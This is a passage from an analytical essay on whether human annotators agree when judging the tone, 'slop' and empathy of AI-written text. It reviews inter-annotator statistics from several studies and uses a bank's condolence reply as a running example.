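A more recent complaint is that AI writes "slop", a popular word for generic, low-quality text that seems to come from a model. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tried to make this complaint measurable. They asked 19 people who worked in language technology, writing, linguistics, philosophy and related fields to define slop and list its characteristics, then grouped the answers by theme and merged similar themes. Nine people mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors, seven repetition and only three tone.

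The researchers turned these ideas into a guide with 11 codes, or error types, and hired five professional copy-editors to try it. Each editor marked the same ten news articles and ten short answers, then met the others to compare results. Most disagreements were about method and vocabulary. For example, some editors marked every fault and others only the worst, and they disagreed on whether "fluency" meant natural language or correct grammar. After the discussions, seven codes remained.

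| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Density | Many words with little information |
| Relevance | Content that doesn't serve the question or purpose |
| Factuality | False, invented or misleading claims |
| Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where the text needs one |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns |
| Coherence | Poor organisation, or an argument that is hard to follow |
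| Tone | Unnatural phrasing, wordiness, needlessly difficult words, or a voice that doesn't suit the context |

"Tone" here covers much more than the attitude a text conveys. It combines four of the original 11 codes, and even the narrowest of these, also called tone, included excessive formality, which is a matter of register. The codes also overlap, as MQM's do. For example, a wordy sentence that says little fits both Density and Tone, and a missing point of view fits both Bias and Tone.

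### What three editors agreed on

Three of the five editors went on to the main study. Each marked 71 news articles and 41 answers to web searches, including 45 articles and 10 answers that all three marked. The articles averaged 871 words and the answers 55. Some articles were by journalists, some by AI models, and some by models told to avoid sounding like AI. For each text, the editor first decided whether it was slop overall, then highlighted faults and gave each highlighted span one or more codes.

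The editors hardly agreed in their overall verdicts on whether a text was slop. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs of editors was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, and Gwet's AC1 was 0.07, 0.16 and 0.21. Shaib and colleagues say the kappas look poor because slop was uncommon, but the editors applied the label to about 36% of texts. Two editors who each chose 36% of the texts at random would reach an AC1 of about 0.15, so the observed agreement was little better than chance. Agreement was somewhat better for news alone, where one pair reached a kappa of 0.29, but the other two pairs had only 0.06 and −0.15.

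The highlighted spans seem to match much better. Overlap between highlights was 0.80, 0.67 and 0.64 for the three pairs of editors, which the researchers call moderate to high agreement. But this measure doesn't correct for chance, and it gives a score of 1.0 wherever neither editor marked anything. For news, the researchers applied it paragraph by paragraph, so two editors who each marked one paragraph in ten, and never the same one, would score 0.80. The pair who scored 0.80 were the two editors who marked the least, averaging 5.9 and 3.7 spans per article compared with 12.6 for the third editor. Blank paragraphs could therefore account for much of the apparent agreement.

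The table shows agreement on whether a code applied anywhere in a text, so two editors could agree that an article had a fault of tone even if they highlighted different sentences.

| Code | Texts in which at least one editor used it | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 74.5% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Tone | 70.9% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Relevance | 69.1% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Coherence | 50.9% | 0.11 | 0.51 |
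| Density | 49.1% | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Bias | 32.7% | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Factuality | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.75 |

Shaib and colleagues consider the last four codes dependable because their AC1 is above 0.5, and advise caution with the other three, which they say require more interpretation. However, AC1 rises steadily down the table as the codes become rarer, while kappa shows no such trend. The pairwise results imply that each editor found factual errors in about 14% of texts on average. Editors marking texts at random at that rate would reach an AC1 of about 0.69, not far below the observed 0.75. Kappa for factual errors was 0.51 for one pair of editors and close to zero for the other two pairs.

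For Tone, even the AC1 of 0.24 is no higher than chance would produce. The published figures for each pair of editors imply that at least one editor found a fault of tone in 39 of the 55 shared texts. In 30 of those, only one editor did. Two or more editors found one in the other 9, including 3 texts where all three did. If each editor had marked as many texts as they actually did, but at random, about 12 texts would have had marks from two or more editors.

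These results are consistent with editors agreeing on where a text is weak but not on whether the fault is tone. The evidence for disagreement about tone is much stronger than the evidence for agreement about location. The results also don't show that tone is harder to judge than structure or coherence, because with 55 texts, kappas of 0.01 and 0.13 could easily differ by chance.

The Tone code is so broad that it is hard to say what the editors disagreed about. In the paper's example of a passage that all three marked for Tone, the subject is the word "witch", and one sentence reads "It is not merely a word but an archetype". According to the researchers, the editors objected to the passage's coherence and fluency, so even this unanimous case may have had nothing to do with the writer's attitude towards the reader. A narrower code wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem, because agreement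 on register errors in translation, which were defined much more narrowly, was also close to zero.

Experts can agree well about AI-written news when they have something definite to check. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts judging the quality of the sources reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83. On a validation set, alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the researchers refined the guidelines. An editor can look up who published a source but has no comparable way to check whether a sentence sounds impersonal.

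### How the codes related to the verdicts

The editors were more likely to call a text slop if it had more marked faults. The correlation was 0.70 for news and 0.51 for answers. Shaib and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate which codes were associated with the verdict. Across all the texts, every code was, most strongly Relevance, followed closely by Density and Tone. The two kinds of text differed:

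| | Codes that predicted a verdict of slop |
|---|---|
| News articles | Coherence, Tone, Density, Relevance, Bias |
| Answers to searches | Factuality, Structure |

The researchers suggest that Density, Relevance and Tone may have mattered less in the answers because these were so short. The answers were about as long as a bank's reply to a customer, but served a different purpose. Someone searching for a fact mainly needs it to be correct, whereas Ms Hall would also care how the bank mentions her mother's death.

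Tone helped predict the verdict even though the editors couldn't agree on it. The editors gave their verdicts before they marked any faults, so a halo effect like the one Hosking and colleagues suspected may have influenced their marks. An editor who disliked an article might find its tone impersonal, while another who liked it might pass the same sentences without comment.

The combined results also hide differences between the editors. In news, the first editor's verdicts were associated with Density, Relevance, Factuality and Bias, and the second editor's only with Density. None of the codes reliably predicted the third editor's verdicts, although that editor marked the most faults. A bank that used the combined model to set severity weights would be averaging three different views of what makes writing bad.

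Editors who disagree with each other may still be consistent individually. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) tested consistency on audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening on screen. One expert in Italian and one in German judged some of the descriptions twice. Agreement between their first and second overall ratings had kappas of 0.72 and 0.80. For error tags, the average overlap between the two rounds was 0.53 and 0.56, where 1 means identical tags. Kappa and tag overlap are too different to prove that the overall ratings were more consistent, and two people are a very small sample. Still, an editor's overall rating can evidently be quite stable even when the errors they tag change between readings.

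### Correcting the text

An editor can also judge a text by rewriting what is wrong with it. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) collected such corrections from professional writers, most of whom had a degree in creative writing or were studying for one. In a preliminary study, eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. Their descriptions fell into 50 groups, which the researchers reduced to seven categories. Eighteen writers then used these categories while editing 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B.

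The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph.

| Category | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% |
| Cliché | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense | 17% together |

None of the categories is called tone, although several writers complained that the AI's overall tone was impersonal and mechanical. The writers chose "other" only ten times, which suggests the list covered most of what they wanted to correct, but it doesn't show that they understood the categories in the same way. Shaib and colleagues, who reused some of these edits, recoded awkward phrasing, cliché and even inconsistent tense as Tone. On that basis, at least 45% of the edits would count as corrections of tone.

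Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs so that the researchers could measure agreement. One averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the others averaged 6.0 and 6.3. The overlap between the spans they chose was 0.57, but it fell to 0.23 when the category also had to match. The writers therefore seem to have chosen the same category for about 40% of the text that two of them changed. With these categories, choosing at random would give about 20%.

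The 0.57 is lower than the overlap between the copy-editors, but it may be better evidence of agreement because, with so many edits per paragraph, few paragraphs can have been left unedited. It is still not corrected for chance.

People can object to the same words for different reasons. When three writers edited a model's description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", two called the phrase a cliché and the third called it unnecessary exposition. One shortened it to "The numbers stared back", one wrote a new image, and one deleted it. Both labels are reasonable, because a stock comparison often tells readers what they could have worked out themselves.

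To test whether the edits improved the text, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 12 of the writers to rank three versions of a paragraph: the AI's original, a writer's edit and an AI's edit. Three writers ranked each of 200 sets without knowing which version was which, and no writer ranked a paragraph they had edited.

| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Edited by a writer | 1.50 |
| Edited by AI | 1.99 |
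| Unedited | 2.51 |

The writers ranked the human edit first 65% of the time and the unedited paragraph last 60% of the time. Their agreement was 0.505 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, but three people ranking at random would average 0.33. If the researchers calculated W for each set and averaged it, 0.505 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.26 between two writers' rankings. Individual rankings often differed, but across 600 rankings the writers clearly preferred edited text.

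Writers can therefore improve a text in ways their colleagues recognise, even if those colleagues would have labelled the faults differently. However, the judges came from the same group as the editors, and all had learned the same list of faults. Other readers, such as a bank's customers, might have different tastes. The rankings also compare whole paragraphs, so they don't show which of the eight or so edits helped.

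Which spans are marked may matter less than how they are edited. The AI's edits had an average rank of 1.99 both in the half of the sets where it rewrote spans a writer had marked and in the half where it chose the spans itself. Low agreement on spans is less worrying if several different sets of corrections would all improve the text, but it remains a problem for anyone who wants to compare two chatbots by counting their faults.

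Corrections also help in judging tone because an editor can add what is missing. About 8% of the writers' edits were mainly insertions. An editor could add "We are sorry that your mother has died" to the bank's cold two-line reply to Ms Hall. Another editor might choose different words and still agree that the reply needed a condolence. The bank would then have to decide when two corrections count as the same, which is harder than comparing labels.

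In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors in India corrected AI-written answers to patients' questions about cataract surgery. They generally found the answers well written but too long, sometimes inaccurate and overly formal. One said the answers needed few changes, "but I still change it to sound more natural for the patient". Unlike the writers, the doctors had specific readers in mind, which is closer to the bank's situation. But these are the doctors' own accounts and don't show whether two doctors would have changed the same sentences.

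A correction also creates a preference rating, since an editor presumably prefers the new version. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used the writers' edits as preference ratings to train models that score writing quality. The two versions are usually much more alike than two separately written answers, so the reason for the preference is easier to see. In a test, nine professional writers' preferences matched the best model's scores 66% of the time. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring version only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other on the model's ten-point scale, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart.

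These tests concern writing quality in general, but a bank could test tone alone in the same way. One editor would correct the tone of a reply, leaving the facts and layout unchanged, and other people would choose between the two versions without knowing which was the original. If they consistently preferred the corrected version, the bank would have evidence that the fault was real, even if nobody agreed on what to call it.

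### Naming the attitude in a sentence

The copy-editors had to find a fault, mark its boundaries and choose a code, so they could disagree at any stage. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, July 2026) removed the question of boundaries by having 24 linguistics students label whole sentences from 22 English TED talks. The students first decided whether a sentence was evaluative, meaning it expressed a feeling or an opinion. If it was, they chose one or more of three categories: Affect for emotions, Judgement for assessments of people's behaviour or character, and Appreciation for assessments of things.

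Human speakers gave the talks, and the students described attitudes without judging whether they suited the audience. But a text's attitude towards its subject is part of its tone, and people who disagree about what that attitude is are unlikely to agree on whether it is appropriate.

Agreement on whether a sentence was evaluative was above a kappa of 0.5 in four of the 11 subject areas, but much lower in history and psychology. For the three categories, agreement ranged from an alpha of about −0.04 to 0.54, depending on the category and subject. Different students worked on different subjects, so the variation may be due more to the students than to the talks.

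The students often disagreed about what the speaker was evaluating. One labelled "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as Appreciation, because it describes a period of time. Another chose Judgement, perhaps because people more often call someone's behaviour weird. Long sentences caused a different problem. In one, a speaker said that biologists get "furious" and that there is "absolutely" no evidence of life beyond Earth, and each student labelled a different half. Judging whole sentences had avoided disputes over where a labelled passage should start and end, but it let students respond to different parts.

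Imamovic and colleagues also blame implicit meanings, fatigue and the students' English, since none was a native speaker. The students discussed difficult examples in class but had no time to compare their annotations and revise them. An experienced annotator labelled a sample of the same sentences. In talks about entertainment, the students had agreed fairly well with each other on which sentences were evaluative, but agreement fell sharply once the researchers included the experienced annotator's labels. The students may have shared a misunderstanding, in which case their agreement was reliable but not valid.

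More discussion might have helped. The paper cites Read and Carroll's 2012 study of book reviews, in which two annotators discussed their disagreements halfway through. Their average F1 was 0.70 for finding evaluative phrases, but only 0.52 for Affect, 0.57 for Appreciation and 0.59 for Judgement.

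## Marking specific behaviours in chatbot replies

The Tone code covered so many faults that the copy-editors hardly agreed on when to use it. Annotators might agree more if they recorded something narrower, such as whether a reply responds to the user's feelings. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) compared such labels with ratings and side-by-side choices for the same chatbots.

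### Labels, ratings and choices in ABC-Eval

Students held 400 typed conversations with four chatbots. Each conversation was about 30 messages long, and the students rated it from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including emotional understanding and overall quality. After every second conversation, they also chose the better of the last two on each quality.

Paid annotators who had not taken part in the conversations then judged them in four ways. They rated whole conversations on the same eight qualities, rated each chatbot reply separately, and chose between two conversations shown side by side. In the fourth method, ABC-Eval, they marked whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as contradicting itself or ignoring the user. A reply is marked "empathetic" if it shows an understanding of someone's emotions and reacts appropriately, and "lack of empathy" if it misunderstands the emotions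 or reacts inappropriately, as "Great news, Sarah!" does.

A second annotator repeated the work on 100 conversations and 50 pairs. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was higher for most of the behaviour labels than for most of the ratings and choices. Ratings and choices produced similar agreement, except that annotators agreed more on which of two conversations was better overall than on an overall score for one conversation.

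Training may explain some of the labels' advantage. Annotators first labelled three practice conversations, read explanations of their mistakes, and could continue only if they made few mistakes on the third. Finch and colleagues describe no such training for the ratings or choices. They also refined the label definitions over several pilots, but took the rating definitions unchanged from an earlier paper.

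The pilots suggest that the number of labels matters too. In the first, annotators had to keep four to nine labels in mind at once, and alpha was 0.18. It rose to 0.49 after the researchers split the work into tasks with no more than four related labels. The second group of annotators was also better educated, but among graduate students alone alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50. These figures come from only a few conversations, but a bank with many questions about tone would still be wise to spread them over several readings.

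### How well two people agreed about empathy

Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, published agreement figures for nine of the labels, based on 1,634 replies that two annotators judged. The alphas in the last column follow from those figures.

| Behaviour | Share of replies labelled | Raw agreement | F1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
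| Incorrect fact | 7.5% | 95.2% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Ignores the user | 10.4% | 92.0% | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Redundant | 7.9% | 93.5% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Empathetic | 37.8% | 77.1% | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Irrelevant | 16.0% | 85.4% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Contradicts common sense | 20.4% | 81.9% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Lack of empathy | 14.1% | 86.3% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Contradicts the user | 9.2% | 90.5% | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Contradicts itself | 6.2% | 93.1% | 0.44 | 0.41 |

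"Empathetic" has the lowest raw agreement but the fourth-highest alpha because annotators used it far more often than the other labels. They agreed about empathy at least as well as about whether a chatbot had contradicted itself, even though contradiction sounds more objective. Spotting a contradiction requires remembering the whole conversation, while a clumsy reaction to someone's feelings is usually visible in the last exchange.

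An alpha of 0.51 is far higher than the copy-editors' agreement on Tone, though the texts and annotators were very different. It is still too low to rely on one annotator's judgement. When one annotator marked a reply as lacking empathy, the other agreed only about half the time.

Other estimates for empathy vary. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Results Speak* that agreement on empathy, restraint and emotional tone levels off at a correlation of about 0.45. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues had experts annotate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The experts agreed well overall, but their agreement on each component of empathy depended on how clear, complex and subjective it was. The 0.45 limit may therefore apply to particular questions rather than to empathy in general.

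### Which method predicted quality

Finch and colleagues also tested how well the annotators' judgments predicted the students' verdicts on overall quality. Only the students had taken part in the conversations, so this is a better test of validity than agreement between annotators. Emotional understanding, relevance and consistency were among the qualities most closely related to the students' verdicts. For these qualities, the behaviour labels generally predicted the verdicts best and side-by-side choices worst.

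The researchers then counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each method could distinguish at the 5% significance level. The counts for emotional understanding varied widely between methods.

| Method | Pairs of chatbots told apart |
|---|---|
| "Lack of empathy" label | 5 |
| "Empathetic" label | 3 |
| Rating of the whole conversation | 3 |
| Rating of each reply | 1 |
| Choice between two conversations | 0 |

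Side-by-side choice was at a disadvantage because it produced less data. The researchers gave every method the same number of conversations, but 32 conversations contain about 480 replies to label, while each pair of chatbots had only 32 choices. If the tests treated replies from the same conversation as independent, they also made the labels look more sensitive than they were.

Labelling a conversation with the final set of labels took a typical annotator 15.2 minutes, compared with 2.8 minutes for rating a conversation and 4.4 for choosing between two. Five people could rate a conversation in the time one person took to label it, but the researchers didn't test whether the average of five ratings would have been just as good. They concluded that ratings of whole conversations may be the most cost-effective measure of overall quality, and recommended the labels for finding specific strengths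 and weaknesses.

The study evaluated chatbots chosen in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so its findings about them are out of date. The chatbots reacted appropriately to the user's emotions in about 40% of their replies and lacked empathy in 5% to 15%, depending on the chatbot.

### How models word a refusal

The empathy labels still require annotators to judge whether a reaction is appropriate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, mostly avoided such judgments. Their taxonomy of how language models refuse requests draws on linguists' research into how people refuse. A refusal threatens what linguists call the other person's face, the self-image that people want others to respect. The person refusing often protects it with an apology, a hedge or an explanation.

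The coder first records whether the reply did what the user asked. If not, the coder records the reason given, whether the refusal is explicit, and which of 11 other features accompany it. Two authors independently coded 100 replies, of which 77 were refusals.

| What the coders recorded | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reply did the task fully, partly or not at all | 100% | 1.000 |
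| Reason for refusing: none, inability, policy or ethics | 100% | 1.000 |
| Explicit or implicit refusal | 97.4% | 0.820 |
| Apology or regret | 100% | 1.000 |
| Hedge, such as "I may not be able to" | 100% | Undefined |
| Explanation before the refusal | 100% | 1.000 |
| Praise for the user or agreement with them | 100% | 1.000 |
| Solidarity or empathy | 100% | 1.000 |
| Statement that the request is wrong | 98.7% | 0.970 |
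| Other help actually given | 98.7% | 0.959 |
| Other help or another topic offered | 96.1% | 0.916 |
| Alternative presented as morally better | 100% | 1.000 |
| General moral principle | 100% | 1.000 |
| Mention of being an AI or of its role | 100% | 1.000 |

Kappa for hedges is undefined because neither coder found any. Observed and expected agreement were both 1, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. The check therefore can't show whether the coders would recognise the same hedges. When Li and colleagues later compared two AI judges on 75 refusals, one judge found a single hedge and the other found none. The judges agreed on 98.7% of the refusals, but kappa was exactly zero.

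The perfect kappa for explanations is almost as fragile, because it depends on two replies. If one coder had missed one of them, kappa would have dropped to 0.66. Kappa is lower for explicitness than for offers of other help, even though the coders disagreed on fewer replies (two versus three), because implicit refusals were rarer.

Agreement is high for the more common features, partly because of the codebook's rules. A reply counts as calling the request wrong only if it does so explicitly, so naming the type of content isn't enough. Coders who are unsure whether a feature is present leave it unmarked. This rule probably improves agreement, but it also leaves subtler disapproval unmarked.

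The coders had also written the rules and discussed disagreements in three practice rounds, so people new to the codebook would probably agree less. GPT-5.5, using the written rules and 25 coded examples, matched the humans' final labels with a kappa of 0.925 for apologies but only 0.585 for alternatives presented as morally better. Either the model was poor at the second task or the written definition leaves out something the coders understood.

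With these codes, the researchers could measure changes in wording. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. The count doesn't show whether this is an improvement, since one user might find the newer refusals brusque and another might be glad not to get a stock apology.

Even if annotators agreed perfectly on which refusals were empathetic, that wouldn't show how the refusals affect users, because the code covers both real concern and stock phrases. Some of the refusals coded as empathetic implied that the user was mentally ill, which Li and colleagues think could feel like an accusation, though they didn't ask users. They had to go beyond the annotations to argue that certain refusals are unsuitable. For example, they criticise refusals that condemn requests from people who self-harm, because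 clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude towards these people.

### When "not X but Y" suits its context

In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to judge appropriateness directly. They studied the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which many readers regard as a chatbot habit. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as human writers. But the construction is also an ordinary way to correct a mistake, so annotators can't mark every use as a fault.

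The researchers give the example of a sentence saying that a computer's bottleneck is not the processor but the disk. The sentence is useful to someone who has just upgraded the processor and seen no improvement. It is pointless if nobody has mentioned the processor, and repetitive if the answer has already ruled the processor out.

The decision tree has six steps. In the first three, the annotator checks for defects: a false or contradictory claim, a view attributed to someone who doesn't hold it, and a contrast that disrupts the reader's understanding. If there are none, the annotator asks whether the asserted point (Y) really replaces the rejected one (X), whether the context gives a reason to reject X, and whether rejecting X adds anything. A use that passes every step is substantive. One that fails any of the last three is optional, meaning correct but unnecessary.

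Two annotators with a background in linguistics independently judged 100 uses. They agreed on 77 when choosing among substantive, optional and defective, and on 66 when choosing among seven labels that also record which step a use failed. The researchers call this moderate agreement. If the annotators used the labels in about the same proportions as in the main sample, the two figures correspond to kappas of about 0.55 and 0.48. Much of the drop from 77 to 66 would then be because annotators are less likely to agree by chance when there are more labels.

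In the main sample of 307 uses, 141 were substantive, 162 optional and only 4 defective. An AI model assigned these labels and the researchers audited them, so the exact shares are uncertain. In error annotation, an annotator who looks only for incorrect sentences would pass nearly all the optional uses, although these are the uses that make the habit tiresome.

### Present or out of place

A computer search can easily find "not X, but Y" in a text, though Peng and colleagues' search missed some variants. Deciding whether the phrase belongs there was much harder, even for trained linguists with a decision tree. Likewise, Li and colleagues' coders could agree that a refusal contained an apology without deciding whether it needed one. The studies differ too much to measure how far agreement falls when coders judge whether a feature is appropriate instead of whether it is present. But a drop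 is consistent with evidence from translation, where professionals agreed closely on whether a text used a formal "you".

People apparently agree more about a text's visible features than about what it conveys. The November 2026 study *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* offers some support for this. Eight annotators rated the similarity of 90 pairs of chatbot answers, with three annotators per pair. Agreement (alpha) was 0.606 for form, which included layout, sentence construction and register, but only 0.329 for meaning and 0.373 for overall similarity.

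That result provides little evidence about register, because the annotators may have agreed mainly about layout. Ratings of form were most closely related to the use of lists, and the researchers had edited some answers to vary features such as headings and bullet points.

Similarity also differs from appropriateness. Annotators had to judge how alike two answers were and ignore which was better. "Great news, Sarah!" and "Wonderful news, Sarah!" are almost identical in form, but both are inappropriate for Ms Hall.

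### Splitting "cold tone" into questions

A bank can write a brief that lets annotators judge some aspects of appropriateness by checking what a reply contains. For example, a brief for messages to bereaved customers might require an expression of sorrow before any account details, the words "your mother" or the equivalent, and a contact for questions. Annotators could then check each requirement instead of deciding whether a reply is cold.

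The bare reply reads: "Dear Ms Hall, we have closed the account. The reference is 40718. Yours sincerely, the Bereavement Team."

The standard reply reads: "Dear Ms Hall, we are sorry for your loss. Your mother's account is closed. The reference is 40718. Direct any queries to the helpline. Yours sincerely, the Bereavement Team."

The personal reply reads: "Dear Ms Hall, your mother banked with us for forty-one years, and we were lucky to have her. Her account is now closed. The reference is 40718, and Priya at the Leeds branch will gladly help if anything is unclear. Yours sincerely, the Bereavement Team."

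| Question | Bare | Standard | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply say that the bank is sorry about the death? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it do so before any account details? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it call her "your mother"? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it name a contact for questions? | No | Yes | Yes |

Annotators would probably agree on most of these answers, much as an explicit rule helped them agree on translations into the wrong variety of Arabic. Developers can also use the answers to see what to change, even when a reply is cold but has no faulty phrase to highlight.

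But the standard reply gets full marks and the personal one only half, although many readers would find the personal reply warmer. No question covers the mention of the mother's years as a customer, the friendlier offer of help, or the brusqueness of "Direct any queries to the helpline". The bank could count "we were lucky to have her" as an expression of sorrow, but annotators would then have to decide which other phrases qualify, and some of the original disagreement would return.

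A narrower rule can miss even more. Genesys' *How can I measure empathy without using subjective language?*, a help page for call-centre software, recommends asking whether an agent acknowledged the customer's problem before trying to solve it. The software records a yes if it finds a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I understand". By that test, "I'm sorry to hear about your mum. Great news, Sarah!" would pass and the personal reply would fail.

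The bank could check its questions the way Finch and colleagues checked their labels, by asking other people to rate how cold the replies seem overall and testing whether the answers to its questions predict those ratings. If people kept calling replies cold even when they had passed every question, the bank would need to add a question to the list or a requirement to the brief.

### Comparing the two methods on tone itself

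ABC-Eval comes closest to directly comparing error annotation with preference ratings on tone, because its annotators both labelled empathy and chose the conversation with better emotional understanding. But they labelled whole replies, without marking spans or grading severity, and empathy is only one part of tone. Song and colleagues, and Zhang, Zhao and Eger, compared error marking with direct choices between texts, but they measured the overall quality of translations, not tone specifically.

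Peng and colleagues asked AI judges to choose between an original answer containing a "not X but Y" contrast and a version that kept only Y. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, Claude Sonnet 5.5's average preference for the original was 0.632 when the contrast served a purpose and 0.630 when the context gave no reason for it. In one case the model described the sentence as "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately". Human raters might also reward a pleasing phrase that doesn't belong, but the study didn't test them.

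A direct test would use the same replies, brief and annotators for both methods. Half the annotators would mark faults of tone first and choose between replies a few weeks later, and the others would do the reverse. All would repeat part of each task, so that researchers could distinguish an annotator's inconsistency from differences in taste between annotators. To test validity, the researchers could also ask recently bereaved bank customers which replies they would rather have received.
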